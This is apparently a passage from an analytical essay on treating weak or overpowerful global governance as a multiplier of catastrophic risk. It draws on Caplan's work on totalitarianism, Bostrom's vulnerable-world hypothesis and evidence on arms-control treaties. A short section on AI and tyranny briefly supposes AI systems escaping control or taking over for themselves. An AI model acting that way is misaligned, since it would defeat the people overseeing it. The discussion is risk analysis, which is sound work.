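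The ranges are also wide. Given a war, the chance of catastrophe through new weapons runs from 0.09% using the low ends to 10.5% using the high ends. poppinfresh warns that the probabilities are not robust and may change by a factor of ten with more research. The chance of war is also disputed. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it at about one in three over roughly the next 30 years. If that rate held until 2100, the chance would be about 65%, and war would contribute nearly 2 percentage points instead of 1.1.

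poppinfresh notes that the total lines up with Ord's guess of about 1.7 points. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures rest on judgement and poppinfresh knew Ord's when building the model.

The model leaves out the path most relevant to global governance. Tension between great powers could make it harder to cooperate on pandemics, climate change or new technology even if no war follows. poppinfresh was too unsure of this effect to estimate its size, or even to be confident of its direction. The United States and Russia reportedly held up a treaty on autonomous weapons, which suggests that tension does harm. But a divided world may be less likely to adopt the same bad policy everywhere, and frightened states may invest more in defences. For some hazards, then, the multiplier for poor cooperation could be close to 1, or even below it.

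Several academics whom poppinfresh consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it leaves out how new weapons feed back into international tension, and that it ignores smaller states that might build such weapons or start a regional war that spreads. These omissions are serious, but because the model's steps are written down, a critic can change one and see how much the result changes.

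### The "threat multiplier"

The phrase "threat multiplier" became common in security policy after 2007, when the American research organisation CNA published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*. Its advisory board of retired generals and admirals warned that climate change would worsen problems such as food and water shortages in already unstable countries. Military planners could use the phrase to take climate change seriously without claiming that warming starts wars by itself.

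One criticism of calling climate change a "threat multiplier" is that often nobody has measured the effect. People who use the phrase rarely say which threat they mean or how large the factor is, though the size matters because a factor of 1.01 and a factor of 10 are both multipliers. They also seldom check whether climate change might add a fixed amount of risk instead. The same criticism applies to anyone who calls weak institutions a multiplier without addressing these points.

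Ord's interview with Wiblin and colleagues shows how much the missing numbers matter. Ord guesses that climate change has about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe over the century, and that it contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. He is sceptical of stories in which two rare disasters coincide, because two events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening together unless something links them.

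He considers a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would make some other risk ten times as likely. If the other risk is human extinction from a natural pandemic, which he puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the risk of extinction. He finds it more plausible that ordinary warming strains governments and international institutions enough to raise the largest risks by a tenth. In the invented example, where the risk from AI is 8%, a one-tenth increase would add 0.8 percentage points, well over a hundred times as much.

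Poor governance resembles the second case more than the first, because a lasting condition does not need to coincide with anything improbable.

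## Checking for harm that governance causes by itself

One assumption in the invented example is that total risk would fall to zero if nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophes all became impossible, however bad global governance was. An assessor can check this with a removal test, by deleting every other hazard from the model, making governance as bad as it could plausibly become, and asking whether a catastrophe could still happen.

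For small risks, the total is roughly

risk = D + M × H

H is the risk from the other hazards under sound institutions, M is the multiplier for poor governance, and D is the risk that governance creates directly. In a world without the other hazards, H is zero and only D remains. A pure multiplier model has no D, so one plausible catastrophe in that world would show that the model is incomplete, although the missing risk might be tiny.

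Weak institutions do very little harm in this test. A slow outbreak-alert system hurts nobody if there are no outbreaks, and neither does a weapons treaty without inspectors if the weapons cannot exist. Powerful governments, however, can kill on a large scale without any other hazard. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. About 30 million of them starved in the famine that China's government caused with its Great Leap Forward. No international institution has had the power to do anything similar, so the result of the test depends on whether one could acquire that power.

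### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan thinks these regimes were short-lived mostly because of luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of people starved.

Succession was the weak point of these regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work for themselves, and Gorbachev's modest reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union. Caplan argues that new leaders moderated the regimes largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that those countries could overthrow it.

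Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no better society to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable, although one of them might liberalise and make the others look bad.

This argument rests on very few cases, and Caplan admits that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. Leaders may also moderate a regime for reasons unrelated to foreign countries. Stalin's purges killed many senior communists, so his successors had a personal interest in ending the terror. Officials in a world government would have the same interest.

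### Five probabilities

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also explains how the estimate would change if he learned certain facts about the future:

| What he learns | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
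| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so in his view political unification matters far more than genetic technology. His figures also imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at 20% or less, because a 20% chance of unification followed by a 25% chance of tyranny would account for the whole 5%.

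The 25% is the chance of tyranny given that the world has one government, which may differ from the effect of creating one. If a totalitarian state conquered everyone else, the tyranny would have caused the single government. Caplan thinks this is unlikely and expects any world government to begin democratically. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan finds it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. If Bostrom is right, keeping international institutions weak would remove less of the risk than the table implies.

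80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1% over roughly the next century. This is compatible with Caplan's 5% over the next thousand years, which comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. Both estimates are guesses. 80,000 Hours notes that its figure is low partly because it expects people to resist, so the figure is not a reason to stop resisting.

### When a dystopia is an existential catastrophe

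In *The Precipice*, Ord lists three ways humanity could lose its potential: it could go extinct, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or civilisation could survive but become locked into a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he calls one version of the third outcome "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rises to global power. He treats this as a catastrophe in itself rather than a risk factor like great-power war, because it would destroy humanity's potential even if nothing else went wrong.

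Such a regime can be an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't last forever. In a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord says it is one if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. If those chances are still open when the regime falls, it was a "dark age" instead.

Ord and Caplan therefore describe different events. A regime that ruled for a thousand years and then gave way to a free and capable civilisation would meet only Caplan's definition. Ord's definition would also cover a regime that ruled for just 80 years if it left humanity too damaged to survive, which Caplan's would exclude. An assessor who copies Caplan's 5% into a table of existential risks is probably overstating his view.

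### How AI could make tyranny last

According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes have always fallen to some combination of outside competition, resistance at home and political change over time, especially when power passes to a new leader. Several recent works argue that AI could weaken all three.

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing if machines did all the work and fighting. She also points out that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died. That would solve the succession problem more completely than the brain scans and longer lifespans that Caplan worried about in 2008.

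Outside competition is harder to eliminate. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if humanity settles other star systems and they are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might hold them indefinitely. This would protect a dictator from invasion, but it would also protect free societies, whose example Caplan thinks undermined earlier tyrannies.

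AI could also bring these dangers forward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen within a decade unless countries agree to slow down. Much of the technology that Caplan expected over a thousand years might then arrive in this century, and it would be wrong to spread his 5% evenly over that period.

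*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because the technology crosses borders, police cannot intimidate software into confessing, and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The last point is weak if Hadshar is right that these citizens would have no power. The difficulty of controlling AI is a more serious problem for a dictator, who would need it to stay obedient for centuries. But an AI that stopped obeying might cause a catastrophe instead of freeing people.

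The best evidence about AI and repression concerns surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population but does not create authoritarian practices. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make tyranny last much longer, because earlier regimes controlled their citizens well enough without it and the real threat to them came from secret sceptics within the party. Today's surveillance systems are therefore weak evidence for permanent tyranny. The argument that AI could solve the succession problem is more important but still almost entirely theoretical.

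### Is governance only the route?

A defender of the multiplier framing can reply that the catastrophe in all these stories is tyranny. On this view, tyranny is one of the hazards, and international institutions only make it more or less likely, just as lax laboratory rules make a virus more likely to escape.

This reply is partly right, because tyranny can arise without any international institution. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future by taking hold in one of today's great powers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) also treats AI-enabled global totalitarianism as a form of misuse by large actors. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes export controls on important hardware and legal limits on surveillance, neither of which requires a stronger or weaker United Nations. "Bad global governance" would therefore be a poor name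 for this danger.

But the reply abandons the original model, whose three hazards did not include tyranny. Also, weak institutions make pandemics worse but probably make a global tyranny less likely, because there is less for a tyrant to take over. A single score for "poor governance" therefore can't multiply both risks correctly.

The comparison with laboratories also fails once a tyrannical world government exists. A virus is separate from the rules meant to contain it, so the virus could disappear while the rules stayed bad. But a world government that enslaves everyone is both the institution and the disaster. Institutions can lead to such a government, and once it exists, they are part of the harm.

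### The case for much stronger institutions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starts from the opposite fear. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require material that is difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

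His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their security is at stake.
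- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

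Bostrom's argument treats semi-anarchy as a multiplier, although he does not call it one. Semi-anarchy does no harm in the removal test, because devastation also requires a black ball. The two together would make devastation almost certain.

Changing people's motives would help little against a weapon that anyone could make, since one remaining fanatic might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom therefore considers far more effective policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also have to be strong enough to compel every state to take part, because one country that refused could shelter the person who released a deadly virus.

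Caplan fears these powers, and Bostrom recognises the danger. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because an ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk. His argument covers only institutions that can prevent devastation, which need no power over most other matters. But he also says that one dominant superpower could in theory prevent devastation, and that arrangement would have few safeguards.

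Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a system may not be safer, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he accepts that this too could make oppression more likely. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

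Caplan agrees that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he objects that people often exaggerate such dangers, and that both communists and Nazis came to power by claiming that a grave threat required great sacrifices. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about how likely each danger is, and neither has much evidence.

### Risk at both ends

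If both are partly right, total risk is high when global institutions are very weak, falls as they grow stronger, and rises again when they become powerful enough to rule everyone. Plotted against the power of institutions, it forms a U-shaped curve. The invented example can show this with an added column for tyranny and an added row for a world government. All the new numbers are invented too, and again cover a hundred years:

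| Global institutions | Nuclear war, pandemic or AI catastrophe | Global tyranny | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 22.7% | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Sound | 14.3% | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| World government | 8% | 10% | 17.2% |

The curve does not have to turn upwards. If the chance of tyranny under a world government were 5% instead of 10%, the total would fall to 12.6%, and the world government would be the safest of the three. In this example, it is the safest whenever the chance of tyranny is below about 7%. Caplan's 25% estimate cannot be used to tell whether the chance is above or below that level, because it covers a thousand years.

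Safeguards such as courts, elections and a narrow mandate could also lower the right-hand end of the curve, but nobody knows how well they would work on a global scale. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any such government might decay, and that no free country would then remain outside it.

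The curve compares arrangements once they are in place and leaves out the struggle to create them. Hadshar notes that if one actor controlled advanced AI, there might be less risk of war, misuse and careless competition. But the race to become that actor could first make all three more likely.

Existing institutions are almost certainly far too weak for strengthening them to add more risk than it removes. Adding inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, would not bring the world noticeably closer to tyranny. Caplan worries that global institutions could gain power gradually, and imagines a global environmental agency that slowly acquires control over national economies. He points to the European Union as evidence that countries can give up a surprising amount of sovereignty without being conquered. But he also says world government hardly seems a realistic threat today,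 so his argument is much stronger against a world state than against most proposed reforms.

### Splitting the variable

An assessor can represent both ends of the curve by splitting poor governance into two variables. Weak governance is a multiplier on each hazard and has no probability of its own, while global tyranny is a separate hazard with a definition and a probability. The 2015 entry on bad global governance combined the two, which helps explain why that entry had no probability.

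Tyranny could be defined as one regime, or a few similar regimes, ruling nearly everyone by force, with no opposition able to remove it. The assessor would estimate the chance that tyranny begins within a century, and then the chance that it lasts long enough to ruin humanity's future in Ord's sense. Capture that falls short of tyranny, such as buying votes on the Security Council, counts as weakness because it usually does harm by making an institution worse at its job.

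With weakness as a multiplier, the total is

1 − (1 − T) × (1 − m₁h₁) × (1 − m₂h₂) × (1 − m₃h₃)

where T is the chance of tyranny, each h is the chance of another hazard under sound institutions, and each m is its multiplier. This avoids double counting because weakness appears only inside the other hazards. If a nuclear war and a tyranny happen in the same century, the formula counts that century once.

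The assessor still has to keep the definitions of the hazards from overlapping. In poppinfresh's model of great-power conflict, one path to catastrophe is that the victor imposes permanent totalitarian rule. An assessor who adds tyranny as a hazard should remove that path from the estimate for war, unless the war itself kills enough people to count as a catastrophe. A dictator who takes over the world with obedient AI belongs under tyranny, while an AI system that takes over for itself belongs under AI catastrophe.

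The split makes the model more complicated. With three hazards, the original version needs a probability and a multiplier for each, six numbers in all. The new version needs at least eight, because it adds the chance of tyranny under weak institutions and under sound ones. It could need three more, since tyranny can also change the other risks. Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, so their leaders miss approaching disasters. He adds that these states can be very effective against dangers they take seriously.

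The last three numbers can usually be left out. If tyranny has a 0.5% chance and would double a 14.3% risk from everything else, that doubling adds only about 0.07 percentage points. An assessor still has to estimate each reform's effect on tyranny separately from its effect on everything else. For weapons inspectors, the effect on tyranny would be close to zero, but for Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system it could be larger than the effect on everything else.

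## Estimating the effect from arms control

A weapons treaty offers a fairly clean way to estimate m, the multiplier on another hazard, because the treaty hardly affects the chance of tyranny. Here m is the chance that a weapon spreads or someone uses it if there is no treaty, divided by the same chance with a working treaty. If a country has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme in the next ten years with the treaty in force, and would have a 5% chance without it, m is 2.5.

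A treaty either exists or it doesn't, so researchers can't observe the risk both with and without it. They have to estimate the risk they can't observe from countries that didn't join or from the years before the treaty. Both comparisons can mislead, and most disputes about whether arms control works are about how misleading they are.

### Why good compliance proves little

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s several legal scholars and political scientists concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. In their view, states that break a rule have usually misread an ambiguous text or lacked the means to comply, so consultation and technical help work better than punishment.

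In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answer with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut music funding goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that kept its funding. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

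States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that treaties require little of them. Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that doesn't change any state's behaviour has no depth, even if every state obeys it, and its m is 1.

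They suggest estimating roughly what states would have done without an agreement by assuming either that things would have stayed as they were at the signing or that the existing trend would have continued. By either standard, the first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. It also let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70% by 1985, close to what both sides were planning anyway.

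The START treaty of 1991 looks much deeper, since it cut missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40%. But the Soviet Union collapsed a few months after signing it, and a poorer Russia might have shrunk its arsenal anyway. Downs and colleagues compare crediting the treaty with these cuts to crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War. When the government changes, neither the old level nor the old trend is a good guide to what would have happened without the treaty.

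Their argument also predicts when enforcement matters. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% would both gain from cutting them, but each would gain more by cheating. They can sustain a 5% cut if each punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern should hold for weapons too. The more a treaty requires of its members, the more they gain by breaking it, so a treaty with weak enforcement may survive only because it requires little.

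The Washington Naval Treaty set demanding limits on the size of warships from 1923 but had no enforcement. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations and did little about them. This is good evidence that states exploit a demanding treaty when they expect no punishment. The treaty may still have had an effect, because a ship slightly over the limit may be smaller than the one its navy would otherwise have built. Estimating a treaty's effect therefore requires comparing both compliance and violations with what states would have done without it.

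### Selection effects

A comparison of members with non-members has a further problem, the selection effect. This is the bias that arises when states join the treaties they would have obeyed anyway. It can be very large. Suppose that there are 100 countries, and that 80 of them have little interest in nuclear weapons while the other 20 are tempted. Each uninterested country has a 1% chance of starting a weapons programme within ten years, and each tempted country has a 20% chance. Suppose also that the treaty changes none of this, and that most of the uninterested countries join and most of the tempted ones don't:

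| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested countries | 76 | 4 |
| Tempted countries | 4 | 16 |
| Average chance of starting a programme | 2% | 16% |

Non-members are about eight times as likely to start a programme, although the true multiplier is 1. A researcher who could measure temptation would compare tempted members with tempted non-members and find no difference. But temptation depends partly on what leaders privately want, which no dataset records.

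The best worked example of the problem concerns money rather than weapons. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) used yearly records for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26% of the records where they had accepted the article and in 76% of those where they hadn't. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for economic conditions and still found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27% less likely.

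von Stein noticed that the behaviour changed too early. About four years before countries accepted the article, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. With other conditions held equal, countries in those last four years behaved just like countries that had already accepted it. The Fund itself was partly responsible, because it usually urged a country to make the commitment only after the country had reduced its restrictions or dropped them.

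She then estimated the decision to join and the decision to comply together, so that an unmeasured trait, such as a government's belief in open markets, could influence both. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect the standard method had attributed to the treaty. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the commitment still made it 13% less likely to bring them back, but the effect almost disappeared after that. On this account, the treaty mainly screens governments rather than changing their behavior. Joining takes political effort that an unreliable government won't make, so investors can use membership to identify reliable governments.

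*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) replies that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. It also objects that von Stein's model relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. Using matching, which compares members with similar non-members, it reports effects close to Simmons's original ones. But matching can only adjust for measured differences between countries, and von Stein was worried about the unmeasured ones. The same records can thus support a large effect or almost none, depending on which assumptions a researcher accepts.

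Subtracting every change that happens before a country joins can underestimate a treaty's effect, because a government may change its policy in order to qualify for membership. Von Stein allows for this, and suggests that the Fund may do most of its good by encouraging the conditions that lead countries to join. South Africa similarly dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The wish to join may have contributed to that decision, or the end of the Cold War and of apartheid may explain both decisions.

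### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the optimists' case. More than 190 countries have signed, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

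Selection could have produced much of that impressive record. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Iraq and Libya joined and ran secret programmes anyway, though neither finished a bomb. North Korea tested its first weapon three years after announcing its withdrawal, using facilities it had built up as a member. The record is therefore consistent with a treaty that stops its members, but also with one that determined countries avoid or leave.

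Optimists plausibly argue that arms control works by giving governments information about each other. A government that can rely on inspectors' reports about its neighbour has less reason to build a bomb as insurance. Keohane and Martin made the same argument for institutions in general.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 quantitative studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of these found that membership goes with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This split is weak evidence against the treaty's effectiveness. The studies draw on much the same small set of countries that ever wanted a bomb, so they are far from 13 independent tests, and with so few cases a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

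Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for selection by inferring each government's general attitude to treaties from its record of joining other ones, and adjusting for it when they compared NPT members with non-members. They concluded that ratifying the NPT makes a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is a clever use of existing data, and it probably removes some of the bias. Whether it removes most of the bias depends on why countries join the treaty. A government's willingness to sign conventions on shipping or human rights may be a poor guide to whether it secretly wants nuclear weapons. If that ambition is what keeps countries out, two governments with identical treaty records can still differ in the factor that matters most. The direction of Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is therefore easier to trust than any specific estimate of its size.

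CSIS raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", which would mean that more data of the same kind could never answer it. This concern is reasonable because nearly every country now belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, leaving only a few unusual states for comparison. Among them, India, Pakistan and Israel had many lasting rivalries and military disputes, both of which other research has linked to the demand for nuclear weapons.

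The treaty's benefits may also reach countries that never joined. If inspections in one country reassure its neighbour, the neighbour has less reason to build a bomb, whether or not it is a member. Comparing members with non-members then misses part of the effect, because the treaty has also made non-members less likely to build a bomb. This leads to an underestimate of the NPT's effect, whereas selection leads to an overestimate, and nobody knows which error is larger.

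American power complicates the comparison further. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear programmes. These guarantees and threats surely explain some of these countries' restraint, and a realist would say that they explain all of it and that the treaty only recorded the result. But a government that had already promised in public not to build a bomb was probably easier to press. If so, the treaty and American power each made the other more effective, and, as with the Ebola deaths in Congo, no calculation can divide the credit between them.

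### What 224 studies found

A much broader review, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in *PNAS* in 2022, found less encouraging results for treaties. They collected 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team's own summary, reports measurable progress in only one of the six policy areas they examined, trade and finance. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly failed to produce their intended effects.

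The team also compared four features of treaty design. Only enforcement seemed to help. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

Downs and colleagues would have expected the finding about enforcement. But the choice to include enforcement also creates a selection effect. Governments may agree to penalties only when they already intend to comply, which would make the penalties look more useful than they are. Negotiators may also insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is strongest, which would make them look less useful.

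Enforcement clauses can't fully explain why trade treaties do better, either. According to CTV News, only nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms. Trade treaties may also have an advantage because a country can hurt a partner that raises tariffs by raising its own, without defeating the purpose of the agreement. Retaliating in kind against a rival that builds forbidden weapons would mean building more of them.

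A finding of "no measurable progress" is weak evidence against security treaties, because nuclear wars, unlike tariffs, are too rare to measure year by year. A treaty that halved the yearly chance of nuclear war could prevent an enormous number of deaths without any effect showing in the statistics for decades. The Global Strategy Lab advises that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they have enforcement mechanisms. That may be sensible for most subjects, but it is too strong for catastrophic risks, where even a small reduction would justify a great deal of negotiating.

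The result on transparency also needs careful interpretation, because very different measures count as transparency. A human rights treaty may require only a periodic report that the government writes about itself, while a weapons treaty may let foreign inspectors into a factory. A government can deceive the readers of its own report much more easily than it can deceive inspectors.

Some treaties may even do harm. According to York University, a possible explanation for the perverse results of human rights treaties is that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic rewards and expect few consequences if they break the terms. The Soviet Union treated a weapons treaty in much the same way.

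### Two treaties on similar weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both ban a whole class of weapons, and they differ sharply in verification. *Our WMD treaties are working*, an assessment of several weapons agreements, counts both among those that have helped to curb the spread and use of such weapons, though *Our WMD treaties are working* also accepts that some have had more impact than others. Their histories look very different:

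| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Inspections | None | Routine inspections by a permanent organisation |
| Clearest success | Open programmes ended | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles |
| Clearest failure | Secret Soviet programme | Syria's attacks after it joined |

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. Much of the work took place inside an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

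For that programme, m was at most about 1. It may have been lower, since a ban that other countries obeyed made a secret arsenal more valuable to the one that cheated. The treaty may still have restrained other countries, but the United States' compliance is weak evidence of this because it had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. Here too, the trend began before the treaty. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in the 1980s, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of what they had. By Downs and colleagues' test, the convention was therefore shallower than the tonnage suggests. It probably made the destruction more complete, and it gave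 each side a way to verify the other's compliance.

Syria shows the limits of inspection. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under the threat of American air strikes, and inspectors then oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens more people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

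The inspectors could verify what Syria declared but were much less able to find what it hid. When investigators found a violation, the punishment was slow and mild. Downs and colleagues, citing the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 question about what happens after detection, argue that openness matters mostly because of the reaction it provokes. Syria fits that argument well. The threat of force achieved more in a few weeks of 2013 than the convention's penalties did later, although nobody could have carried out the bargain without the inspectorate.

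This comparison doesn't establish that inspections cause success, because the treaties also differ in other ways. Diplomats negotiated the biological convention in the middle of the Cold War and finished the chemical one after it had ended. Chemical arsenals consist of thousands of tonnes of material in guarded depots, which inspectors can count, whereas a biological programme can start from a few vials and uses much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. The difficulty of inspecting germ laboratories may explain both why the biological convention has no inspectors and why cheating was easy.

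Despite these objections, the evidence firmly supports the conclusion that a large state can break an unverified ban on a huge scale for well over a decade without other governments learning the extent of the violation. The comparison doesn't show how much inspectors would have reduced that risk. We also can't assume that the success against chemical stockpiles would carry over to catastrophic risk, because nerve gas is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, as an engineered disease might.

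### The end of New START

The treaties so far are mostly cases of governance being built. New START is a case of decline that is still under way. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year and required them to exchange detailed data about their forces. It expired on 5 February 2026, but it had been failing for years:

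| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspections, at first because of Covid-19 |
| 2023 | Exchanges of data, after Russia suspended its participation |
| February 2026 | The legal limits |

On the 0-to-3 scale applied to the Biological Weapons Convention, New START might have scored 3 for verification in 2019 but only 1 by the end of 2023, while its score for rules stayed at 3 until February 2026. An assessor who dates the whole decline to 2026 will look for the effects of weaker verification in the wrong years.

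In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms-control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) describe a reported handshake deal under which neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a replacement for the treaty. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement about what that replacement might be. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no talks were under way when the six months ended. It said that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time and that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China. Because Kommersant is a Russian newspaper, this account may understate Moscow's share of the blame.

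In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time in any case (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits. China has always refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

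The declaration is better than nothing, since a dialogue could lead to hotlines or warnings of missile tests even without a treaty. But it doesn't replace anything that lapsed, and Vladimir Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

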